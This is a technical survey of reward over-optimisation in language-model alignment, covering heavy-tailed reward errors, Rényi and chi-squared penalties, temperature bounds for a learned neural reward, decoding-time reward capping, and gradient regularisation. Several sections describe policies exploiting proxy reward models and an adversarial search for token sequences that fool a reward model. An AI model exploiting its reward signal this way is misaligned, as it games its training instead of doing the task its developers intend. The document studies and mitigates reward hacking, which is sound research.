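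A heavy tail may also have no visible effect at practical sample sizes. For Student-t errors, Gui and colleagues found clear declines in true reward by n = 512 with up to 6 degrees of freedom, but none with 30. The theory predicts that true reward eventually returns to the reference level in both cases, at a rate of n^(−1/ν) for ν degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

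### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7B model Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had generated from five random starting tokens. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which averages the differences between the logarithm of each top score and the logarithm of the highest score below that top group.

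The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an adversarial optimisation method. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.02 in expected proxy reward, whereas in the numerical example a divergence of 0.02 nats was enough for a gain of 1,000.

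This is reasonable evidence that these two models did not have the extreme scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires, at least where the researchers looked. It has several limits:

- The researchers measured proxy scores, not errors. A heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true reward, though they consider this unlikely.
- A sample of 30,000 says almost nothing about a class with probability 10⁻¹², and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.
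- Light tails don't rule out ordinary over-optimisation. The errors in the three-response example are bounded, yet its true reward collapses.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depend on true reward. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, the curves from those experiments should not have turned down.

Later measurements support that suspicion. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six newer reward models to score responses to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often had larger variance.

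If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n accuracy then rises at first and eventually falls to zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp((difference in means)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

This is about 3,000 when the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, but only 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5. The formula ignores how common correct answers are. They also found that extreme-value distributions fitted the scores from one task and generator reasonably well. These distributions can have light or heavy tails, so the fit alone does not show which kind the scores have.

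They turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated crossing point. With the reward model whose accuracy declined most often, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the problems where more samples hurt. It did not improve accuracy on the problems where more samples helped.

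Gui and colleagues found that tail failures were rare in public response pools covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, and occurred only in code generation. Those pools held just 32 responses per prompt, so a failure that begins at n = 100 would not have appeared.

Estimating the shape of a tail is difficult even with much larger samples. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tails of toxicity scores rather than reward-model scores. Zhou measured them with the tail index, which is zero for exponential-like tails and positive for power laws. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also produced false heavy-tail readings of 0.9 to 1.2, which disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds.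 In Zhou's analysis, detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes at least 31,000 prompts per model when the tail is the top 5% of scores.

### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

One response is to penalise large probability ratios more heavily. With w as the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its reference probability, the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α = log(E_ref[w^α])/(α − 1).

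The Rényi divergence of order α tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). The table gives the divergence for the earlier policy, which raises the probability of a class from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³.

| Order α | 1 (KL) | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 20.7 |

With a limit of 0.02 nats at α = 2, a policy could raise the probability of the class only to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which would add 0.14 to the expected proxy reward instead of 1,000.

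By Hölder's inequality, a limit on D_α bounds the expected proxy reward whenever E_ref[|r̂|^(α/(α−1))] is finite. At α = 2, this requires finite variance. If the tail probability P_ref(r̂ > h) falls as h^(−1.5), the variance is infinite and α must be above 3, so no single order α works for every heavy-tailed distribution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derived the optimal policy under a Rényi limit. Its density ratio is proportional to

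max(0, r̂ − c)^(1/(α−1)),

where c is a cut-off that depends on the limit. At α = 2 this is the chi-squared policy behind inference-time pessimism. The weight grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially, so the optimum can exist where no Gibbs policy does.

They also bound the gain in proxy reward when the probability of a proxy reward above h falls at least as fast as exp(−(h/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. A θ below 1 allows heavy tails but not power laws. The bound grows as D_α^(1/θ). For best-of-n it grows as (log n)^(1/θ), because best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely. In the numerical example, best-of-1,000 gains at most 0.001 from the rare class, although its KL is about 5.9 nats.

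These bounds limit how far the proxy can rise, but they do not guarantee that true reward improves. They are also loose when the policy is close to the reference. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the bound is at least 8.9 times the scale of the tail even for a policy identical to the reference.

To test Rényi penalties, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model against a 0.5B proxy reward model and used a stronger 1.7B reward model as the true reward. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. True reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

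In a second experiment, a model learned to attack an 8B reward model with token sequences, many of which can be nonsense as text. A separate reward model scored the decoded text. These separate scores rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. Here the extreme scores came from weaknesses in the 8B reward model. However, that model received no prompts, unlike in normal training.

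Both experiments used a penalty weight of 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty on the same policy. A larger weight on KL might have prevented some of the same declines, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the order from the effect of a stronger penalty.

### Adapting the selection rule to the scores

A fixed penalty that protects against bad scores also limits the gain from good ones. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore adjust the selection rule for each prompt. With proxy scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their method weights each of n candidates by

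(1 + (α − 1) r̂/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2 the weight is linear in the score. The formula comes from Tsallis divergence, which, like Rényi divergence, depends only on E_ref[w^α].

To choose α, the method measures how closely the top scores crowd towards the maximum of 1. It assumes that the probability of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), and estimates κ by applying the Hill estimator to the distances from 1 of the top √n candidates. It then sets

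α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is usually the median of κ over all prompts. A large κ means that many responses score near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but their scores are bounded, so it is not the kind of heavy tail that causes catastrophic Goodhart.

They justify the rule by comparing upper bounds on the loss of true reward. The linear weights have the smaller penalty for reward errors when many scores are near the maximum, and the exponential weights have the larger gain in proxy reward when high scores are rare. However, a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss, and the comparison uses the same λ for both sets of weights even though the exponential weights are more aggressive at a given λ.

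They tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU with three generating models and four reward models, and on open-ended instructions with a 1.4B model, for n up to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n often declined at large n, while the chi-squared baseline levelled off early. Best-of-Tails beat all three in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a 2B reward model on MATH. In others it matched best-of-n or settled close to the chi-squared baseline.

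The early levelling-off may partly reflect how they define that baseline. Their formula weights each response in proportion to its score, so a response scoring 1 is at most twice as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5. Huang and colleagues' method first subtracts an adjustable cut-off from the score, which lets it concentrate much more strongly on the top-scoring responses.

The estimate of κ is also noisy. Its standard error is about 18% at n = 1,024, where it uses 32 scores, and about 35% at n = 64, where it uses 8. More fundamentally, κ depends only on proxy scores, so many scores near the maximum could mean either that the reward model is easy to fool or that the prompt is easy and most answers are right. With κ₀ set to the median, about half of the prompts get an α above 1.5 however reliable the reward model is.

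## A learned neural reward whose value gap is known at every temperature

The bounds so far take the reward error as given. Higuchi and colleagues instead derive it from the training of a small neural network. Their bound on the value gap includes every power of the temperature explicitly and holds at all temperatures below an unspecified cut-off.

### A reward with one hidden direction

In their model, a prompt and response together form a vector x of d independent standard normal numbers. This normal distribution plays the role of the reference policy. The true reward depends on a single combination of the numbers:

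r*(x) = f(u), with u = θ* · x,

where θ* is an unknown direction of length 1 and f is a polynomial with a finite maximum. The training labels are true rewards plus random noise between −τ and τ, so the network learns from noisy scores and not from comparisons. Because x includes the prompt, the optimised policy can also favour easy prompts, which a real policy cannot do.

The reward model has N neurons. Each applies a fixed polynomial to w · x + b, where w is the neuron's direction and b is an offset. The model's output is a weighted combination of the neurons' outputs. Training first turns the directions towards θ*, then freezes them and fits the output weights on new data.

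The first stage is hard because a random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with θ*. How fast training increases this overlap depends on the shape of f, which can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under the normal distribution. If the lowest non-constant term has degree k > 2, ordinary one-pass training needs on the order of d^(k−1) samples. The function f(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 is a pure degree-4 term, so training needs on the order of d³ samples.

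Weighting each sample by exp(y/λ₁), where y is its label and λ₁ the learning temperature, can reduce this cost. The training signal then contains

y exp(y/λ₁) = y + y²/λ₁ + y³/(2λ₁²) + ...

and the square of this f has a degree-2 term. The number of samples falls to about λ₁²d, ignoring logarithms. With d = 1,000, that is the difference between a billion samples and a thousand, times λ₁² and constants. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, studied a different way round the same obstacle, which is to train on the same batch more than once.

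Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons find the direction whenever λ₁ is above a threshold that does not grow with d. They interpret the threshold as protection against concentrating too early on a few misleading high-scoring samples. But they use the threshold in the proof only to make one term of the series dominate, and they do not show that a lower λ₁ would fail.

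### Three parts of the value gap

The deployed policy is the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward at a second temperature, λ, which can be much lower than λ₁. The target is the Gibbs policy of the true reward at a temperature λ*, which is positive because good open-ended writing rarely means giving one best response every time.

If the fitted polynomial has degree above 2 and rises without limit in some direction, its scores have a heavy upper tail and no Gibbs policy exists. The analysis therefore restricts the deployed policy to a ball of radius R. The ball limits only the part of x in S, the space spanned by θ* and the neurons' directions.

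Let V(λ) be the expected true reward of the true reward's Gibbs policy, V_R(λ) the same quantity after restriction to the ball, and V̂_R(λ) the expected true reward of the deployed policy. Adding and subtracting the intermediate values gives

value gap = [V(λ*) − V(λ)] + [V(λ) − V_R(λ)] + [V_R(λ) − V̂_R(λ)].

The first bracket is the temperature mismatch, which remains even with a perfect reward model. The second is the effect of truncation, and the third is the learning error.

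### Reward variance at low temperature

Since V rises with tilt strength at a rate equal to the variance of true reward, the mismatch is

V(λ*) − V(λ) = ∫ Var_s(r*) ds, for s from 1/λ to 1/λ*.

At low temperature, this variance depends only on the shape of f near its peak. Suppose f falls from its maximum B as B − c h^(2p) at a small distance h from the peak, so that p = 1 for an ordinary quadratic peak. The Gibbs policy then gives h a density proportional to exp(−c h^(2p)/λ). Let z = (B − r*)/λ be the shortfall in true reward, measured in units of λ. A change of variable gives z a density proportional to

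z^(1/(2p) − 1) exp(−z).

This is a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both 1/(2p). The average shortfall is therefore about λ/(2p), and the variance of true reward is about λ²/(2p). If f has several equally high peaks, the flattest ones determine p.

For f(u) = −u², one can compute everything exactly. The Gibbs policy makes u normal with mean 0 and variance λ/(2 + λ).

| λ | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Expected true reward | Variance of true reward | λ²/2 |
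|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | −0.83 | 1.39 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | −0.048 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | −0.0050 | 0.0000495 | 0.00005 |

The approximation is good at λ = 0.1 and poor at λ = 1. Substituting it into the integral gives a loss from temperature mismatch of about (λ − λ*)/(2p). In this example, the loss from deploying at λ = 0.2 when the target is λ* = 0.1 is 0.043, compared with an estimate of 0.05.

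The square law requires a smooth peak and a continuous range of responses. With finitely many responses, the variance falls exponentially once λ is well below the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

Truncation has a smaller effect. If q is the probability that a response from the untruncated policy falls outside the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the second bracket by the standard deviation of true reward times √q/(1 − q). The standard deviation is proportional to λ, so this bound is too. For f(u) = −u² the actual effect is smaller, at most of order λ², and truncation raises the expected true reward because the discarded responses tend to have lower true reward.

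### From prediction error to lost reward

The learning error compares two Gibbs policies at the same temperature, so the earlier path formula for the value gap applies, with the path now running from the true reward to the fitted one:

learning error = −(1/λ) ∫₀¹ Cov_s(r*, e) ds.

Adding a constant to e does not affect the covariance. If M is the largest size of the true reward inside the ball, r* is never more than 2M from its average. Let ν be the distribution of inputs on which the weighted regression in effect fits the reward. Changing from each path policy to ν and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

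|learning error| ≤ (2M/λ) · D · (standard deviation of e under ν).

D is the average along the path of the square root of the coverage coefficient, computed with ν in place of the reference policy. The standard deviation appears because it is the smallest root mean squared error that any constant shift can achieve.

The factor 1/λ may overstate how fast the loss grows as λ falls. The proof replaces the variation in true reward with its maximum, 2M, but near the true-reward end of the path this variation is only about λ/√(2p), which would cancel the 1/λ. An appendix to the paper gives a sharper inequality that keeps the variation and uses a different coverage factor, but the main theorems do not use it.

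### Label weights and proxy weights

The second stage fits the output weights by ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Higuchi and colleagues analyse two weighting schemes.

Label weighting gives a sample with label y the weight exp(y/λ). This favours samples whose noise raised the label, so the fitted reward is too high. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the overestimate is 0.9. But the noise here has the same distribution for every input, so the overestimate is constant and does not change the Gibbs policy. The distribution ν is then the true reward's Gibbs policy inside the ball.

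Proxy weighting, which they call surrogate weighting, uses the weight exp(r₀(x)/λ), where r₀ is an earlier reward model. This is closer to practice, where developers have a learned reward but not the true one. In the version they analyse, r₀ has the directions from the first stage but keeps its initial output weights, which are random signs. They state that the argument also covers repeated refitting, block by block.

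One can write both theorems in the same form. Let W be the largest weight divided by the average weight, m the number of new samples, and 1 − δ the overlap that the successful neurons reach with θ*. For a fixed probability of failure, the absolute value gap is at most a constant times

|λ − λ*|/(2p) + C_R λ + (M D/λ) [√W (1/N + δ) + (W/m)^(1/4)],

up to a small correction to the first coefficient. The constant C_R comes from truncation. Inside the square brackets, the first term is the approximation error of a finite network with imperfect directions, and the second is the sampling error. Uneven weights leave the regression with in effect m/W samples.

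The two schemes differ in D and in how W grows as the temperature falls:

- For label weighting, W grows as λ^(−1−1/(2p)). Responses within about λ of the maximum reward have reference probability of order λ^(1/(2p)), and noise within λ of its maximum has probability of order λ. With f(u) = −u² and τ = 1, the largest weight is 92 times the average at λ = 0.1.
- For proxy weighting, W grows at most as λ^(−s), where s is the dimension of S. The proxy's peak may be narrow in every direction that the network uses, so the region within λ of its maximum may have probability of order λ^s. If the peak is quadratic and lies inside the ball, the exponent is s/2.

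The proxy-weighted bound can be very weak. Unless the neurons' directions coincide or overlap in special ways, S has dimension s = min(N + 1, d). A network with more neurons than input dimensions therefore has s = d.

### The cost of halving the temperature

With a quadratic peak, p = 1, and the coverage factor D held constant, label weights give an approximation term proportional to λ^(−1.75) and a sampling term proportional to λ^(−1.375). Halving λ multiplies the approximation term by about 3.4 and the sampling term by about 2.6. The sampling term falls as m^(−1/4), so offsetting its increase takes 2.6⁴, or about 45, times as much data.

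| Fitting method | Approximation term | Sampling term | Data needed to hold the sampling term fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label weights | × 3.4 | × 2.6 | × 45 |
| Proxy weights, s = 10, quadratic peak | × 11 | × 4.8 | × 512 |
| Proxy weights, s = 10, worst case | × 64 | × 11 | × 16,384 |

The 1/λ in the learning bound contributes a factor of 16 to each data requirement. If the variation in true reward cancelled that factor along the whole path, label weighting would need only 2.8 times the data.

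The theorems also do not show that weighting helps. The same lemmas apply to an unweighted fit, where W stays constant but the reference policy covers the path less well as λ falls. If the fitted reward is close to the true one, D then grows as λ^(−1/4), and halving λ takes 32 times the data instead of 45. Both numbers come from upper bounds, so either method could be better in practice.

### When the coverage factor is not constant

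The fitted reward determines one end of the path, so D can change sharply with temperature. Suppose the true reward is −u² and the fitted reward is −(u − 0.3)², which peaks at 0.3 instead of 0. Under the deployed policy, u has the same variance as under the true reward's Gibbs policy, but its mean is 0.6/(2 + λ). The learning error is exactly the square of that mean. The table uses label weights and R = 4, which makes M = 16, treats u as the only direction in S, and ignores the tiny effect of truncation.

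| λ | Actual learning error | Standard deviation of e under ν | Coverage factor D | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.35 | 1.02 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.13 | 1.38 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.042 | 463 | 63,000 |

The actual loss levels off at 0.09 as the temperature falls, while the bound becomes useless. At λ = 0.01, the true reward's Gibbs policy has a standard deviation of only 0.07 in u, so the fitted peak is more than four standard deviations away, where label weighting gives the regression almost no weight. D stays moderate only if the fitted peak is within order √λ of the true one. This is another reason that lower temperatures require a more accurate fit, and the factor of 45 does not include it.

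### Admissible temperatures

A low target temperature favours a low λ, but the learning terms grow as λ falls. To balance the two, Higuchi and colleagues choose a tolerance η and call a temperature admissible if the learning part of the bound is at most η. They then pick the admissible temperature with the smallest mismatch and truncation terms.

This example uses label weights and a quadratic peak, sets M, D and all unspecified constants to 1, and ignores truncation. The network's approximation error 1/N + δ is 0.001, the tolerance is 0.1 and the target temperature is 0.05.

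| New samples m | Lowest admissible λ | Mismatch at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10⁸ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.12 | 0.035 |
| Unlimited | 0.072 | 0.011 |

Even with unlimited new samples, the target temperature is not admissible, because the network's approximation error is too large. More neurons and better-aligned directions would lower the limit.

A developer could not use this rule as it stands, because it needs an upper limit on D at each temperature, which Higuchi and colleagues assume rather than estimate from the samples. The unspecified constants depend on R and on the neurons' directions, and the constant in the sampling term may also depend on N, so a wider network does not necessarily lower the whole bound. The paper gives no lower bound on the loss, no experiment and no numerical check.

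### Proxy-weighted fitting in language models

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a related weighting on real text. They trained a policy against a reward model, then refitted the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that are more probable under the current policy. The correct weight for a comparison is the product of two probability ratios, one for each response, so it can be very large. Their error bound for the refitted reward model is proportional to the largest weight.

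On a summarisation task with a 1B model, ordinary PPO had a 62.9% win rate against the reference summaries, as scored by an 8B gold reward model. One refit raised the win rate to 71.4% and a second to 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds.

The weights may explain little of this improvement. To control variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty at each refit to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

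### Exact curves and matching bounds in other models

In the example with a misplaced peak, one can compute the true reward at every temperature. If the fitted peak is at a instead of 0.3, the expected true reward is

−(1 − v + a²v²), with v = 2/(2 + λ).

When a is below 0.71, true reward keeps rising as λ falls to 0, so there is no over-optimisation even though the proxy is wrong. When a is larger, true reward peaks at λ = 4a² − 2. For a = 1, it rises from −1 under the reference policy to −0.75 at λ = 2, then falls back to −1 at λ = 0.

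Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse soft best-of-n in a model of this kind. A regression model generates normally distributed candidate answers, and a quadratic reward with a misplaced peak scores them. They calculate the expected error directly instead of bounding it. More candidates always help if the reward is accurate enough, but the best n is finite if the peak is badly misplaced. For a given n, the best temperature is lower when the reward is more accurate.

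Halder and Pehlevan also find that the true reward is generally not the best reward to select with. At a positive temperature, selection moves the answer only part of the way towards the reward's peak, so a reward that peaks somewhat beyond the right answer can do better. They also observed a best n and a best temperature when language models answered GSM8K problems and a second model scored the answers.

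The power-law penalty for lowering the temperature is less severe on the KL scale. For f(u) = −u², each tenfold drop in λ adds only about 1.15 nats of KL divergence at low temperatures. If sampling error sets the limit and D stays constant, the lowest admissible λ falls as m^(−1/5.5), so the KL divergence can grow as (log m)/11.

Aouad and colleagues also find that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the data. They prove that the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) with M comparisons, where p is the fraction of responses that suit a prompt, and at most σ√(2K) with a KL budget of K. A budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore cannot raise the overall limit. They also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain is at least a constant multiple of σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). With a million comparisons and p = 1%, the two logarithms are 9.9 and 2.6 nats, so the theory leaves a wide range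 for the right budget.

For the regularised gap, lower bounds show how much data a given temperature requires. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, reports that researchers have settled the rate for a single decision among A responses with data from the reference policy. Reaching a regularised gap of ε takes on the order of

A C/(ε max{ε, λ})

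samples, where C is the largest ratio of the target policy's probabilities to those in the data. With C fixed, halving λ at most doubles the data requirement. This does not contradict the factor of 45, which comes from an upper bound on a different loss for a neural network. But it suggests that much of that factor may come from the proof or from the particular way of fitting.

Liu also shows that deploying a fitted model without a penalty for uncertainty can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value at low temperature if the data contain many rarely seen responses. The Gaussian model largely avoids this problem because every sample carries information about the same hidden direction, so common responses help the network score rare ones.

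## Experiments that vary the penalty or the reward strength

The theorems describe the Gibbs policy at a given temperature, so an experiment tests them directly only if training or decoding ends near that policy. In the 2022 sweep, changing the KL weight changed how far a run got along the curve of gold score against KL, but not the curve itself. Later experiments varied the KL weight or the tilt strength in other settings, and several ended far from the Gibbs policy.

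### Direct alignment at several penalty weights

Rafailov and colleagues ran an early sweep of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The best known of these methods for training directly on comparisons, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises for each comparison

−log σ(λ[log w(chosen) − log w(rejected)]),

where w is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its reference probability. The quantity λ log w takes the place of the proxy score. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1B to 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at several penalty weights, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Quality fell at high KL much as it had in 2022, often before the first pass through the data was complete.

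A decline that early comes from partly trained policies, and running DPO for longer would not necessarily produce a Gibbs policy. If the data contain one label per pair and the network can fit every label, the loss keeps falling as the log ratios grow, at any λ. Halving λ doubles the log ratio needed to reach a given loss, but the stopping time still determines the final policy.

### Raising the reward strength during decoding

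Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, varied the tilt strength t without any training. They used a decoding method called ARGS, which consults a reward model at every token. It takes the tokens that the language model considers most likely, scores the text so far with each one added, and picks the token with the highest value of

log π_ref(token) + t · score.

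The language model, Qwen3-8B, answered prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. The main experiments on this model and dataset used an 8B Skywork reward model as the proxy. The sweep covered t = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with 1,000 prompts at each setting. GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 of the prompts with answers from ordinary decoding.

The results at t = 0.5 showed no sign of over-optimisation. As t rose, the average proxy reward increased, but the win-tie rate judged by GPT-4 fell below 40%. Because this rate counts ties as successes, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

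Wang and colleagues then capped the score at 5 or at 2. Both caps lowered the proxy reward and raised the win-tie rate at the larger values of t. With the cap at 2, over-optimisation did not appear anywhere in the sweep.

The decoding rule explains much of this. If scores lie between 0 and B, a token can displace the most likely one only if it is at least exp(−tB) times as likely. At t = 2, this threshold is about 1/55 for B = 2 and 1/22,000 for B = 5. The limit applies to each token separately, so deviations can still accumulate over a long answer. It also holds only if scores never fall below zero, which an upper cap alone does not ensure.

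In the three-response example (A dull, B good, C rare and overrated), a cap helps the Gibbs policy by shrinking C's lead over B.

| Cap on the proxy | Proxy rewards of A, B and C | Highest true reward of the Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 3 | 0.202, at t = 1.24 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.403, at t = 2.51 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | approaches 0.970 as t grows |

A cap also removes real differences among good responses. On a second dataset, of Reddit questions, capping changed the average proxy reward from 3.26 to 3.29 for ARGS and from 3.10 to 2.96 for another method, controlled decoding. A score of 2.96 is about the same as with no alignment. These scores come from the reward model that steered the decoding, so they do not measure the effect on true quality.

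As an alternative to capping, Wang and colleagues derived the reward between 0 and B that gives the Gibbs policy the highest expected score under the original reward model. Raising a response's reward increases that expected score if the response's original score is above the policy's current average, and decreases it if the score is below. The best reward is therefore B for every response that scores above the resulting policy's average and 0 for every response that scores below it. In practice, they replace the jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve. Averaged over six comparisons, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as those from unshaped decoding 66.8% of the time.

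This derivation assumes the reward model is correct. With the raw proxy from the three-response example, B and C both score above the threshold while tB is below 6.1, and the true reward climbs to 0.95. Just past 6.1, the threshold rises above B's score, so only C receives the bonus and the true reward drops to −0.55, although the expected proxy reward changes smoothly.

None of these decoders samples from the Gibbs policy over whole responses. ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model meant for finished answers, and the experiments always took the top-scoring token. When Wang and colleagues used controlled decoding with Llama-3-8B, the average proxy reward fell quickly as t rose, which cannot happen under an exact Gibbs policy.

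### Moving the reference policy

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test of whether training reaches the Gibbs optimum. They trained policies with GRPO to summarise Reddit posts. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average proxy scores. They used an 8B gold reward model to label the training comparisons and evaluate the results.

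They compared a fixed KL penalty with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the penalty by the current policy. If every stage reached its optimum, resets would add nothing that a weaker penalty could not. Each stage would multiply the policy by exp(r̂/λ), so i stages would give

π_ref(y) exp(i r̂(y)/λ)/Z,

which is the ordinary Gibbs policy at temperature λ/i. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that, for a 1B Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight they tried matched the gold score of resets. The table gives win rates against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

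| Policy | Before optimisation | DPO | GRPO, fixed KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

At least one of the two procedures must therefore have stopped well short of its optimum. The result also limits the 2022 finding that penalised and unpenalised runs share one curve, because two procedures with the same nominal temperature can reach the same proxy reward but different true rewards. This is consistent with the earlier off-policy refitting experiment, in which measuring KL from the latest policy accounted for much of the improvement.

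### Penalising the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the flatness of the optimum that training finds. After each reset of the 1B model, the policy gradient norm jumped and then declined. As it declined, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses also fell, which means the proxy had become more accurate on those responses.

Gradient regularisation aims for this effect directly. It maximises

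E_π[r̂] − γ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the network's parameters. One update works as follows:

1. Compute g on a batch of responses.
2. Move the parameters a small distance ε along g and compute the gradient again on the same responses.
3. Divide the difference between the two gradients by ε. The result estimates how ‖g‖² changes with the parameters.
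4. Subtract a multiple of this estimate from the ordinary update.

The extra computation is small. In one experiment, updating the policy took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The argument that flatness keeps the proxy accurate has three steps. A small gradient penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes in the parameters barely lower the proxy reward. Under such a policy, similar responses rarely receive very different proxy scores. And if true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a large jump in the proxy must be an error. Suppose two responses are within distance δ, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, and their proxy scores differ by more than K > Lδ. If such pairs have probability P, they raise the reward model's loss above that of the true reward by at least

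2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P.

With K = 3 and Lδ = 1, this is 0.098P nats.

The inequality shows that sharp jumps imply errors, but not that flat regions are free of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could settle on a flat maximum where the proxy is wrong. Their proof also assumes normally distributed, continuous actions, and it is unclear how to measure distance between texts.

If a policy always returns the response with the highest proxy reward, no change of parameters can increase its proxy reward, so its gradient and the penalty are both zero. If the network can represent this policy, it maximises the penalised objective for every γ. In the three-response example, this policy always returns C. With softmax probabilities, the policy only approaches this limit, and the gradient tends to zero. Gradient regularisation must therefore help by changing the path of training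 or the local maximum it reaches, so a theory of global optima cannot explain its results.

### Training without a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues also compared gradient regularisation against a KL penalty and against no penalty, choosing the strength of each regulariser by grid search. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the proxy was a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano, which was also used to measure the win rate. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the proxy was either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a 1.5B judge model that was given the correct answer. All policies were Qwen2.5 models.

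| Task and proxy | Policy size | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
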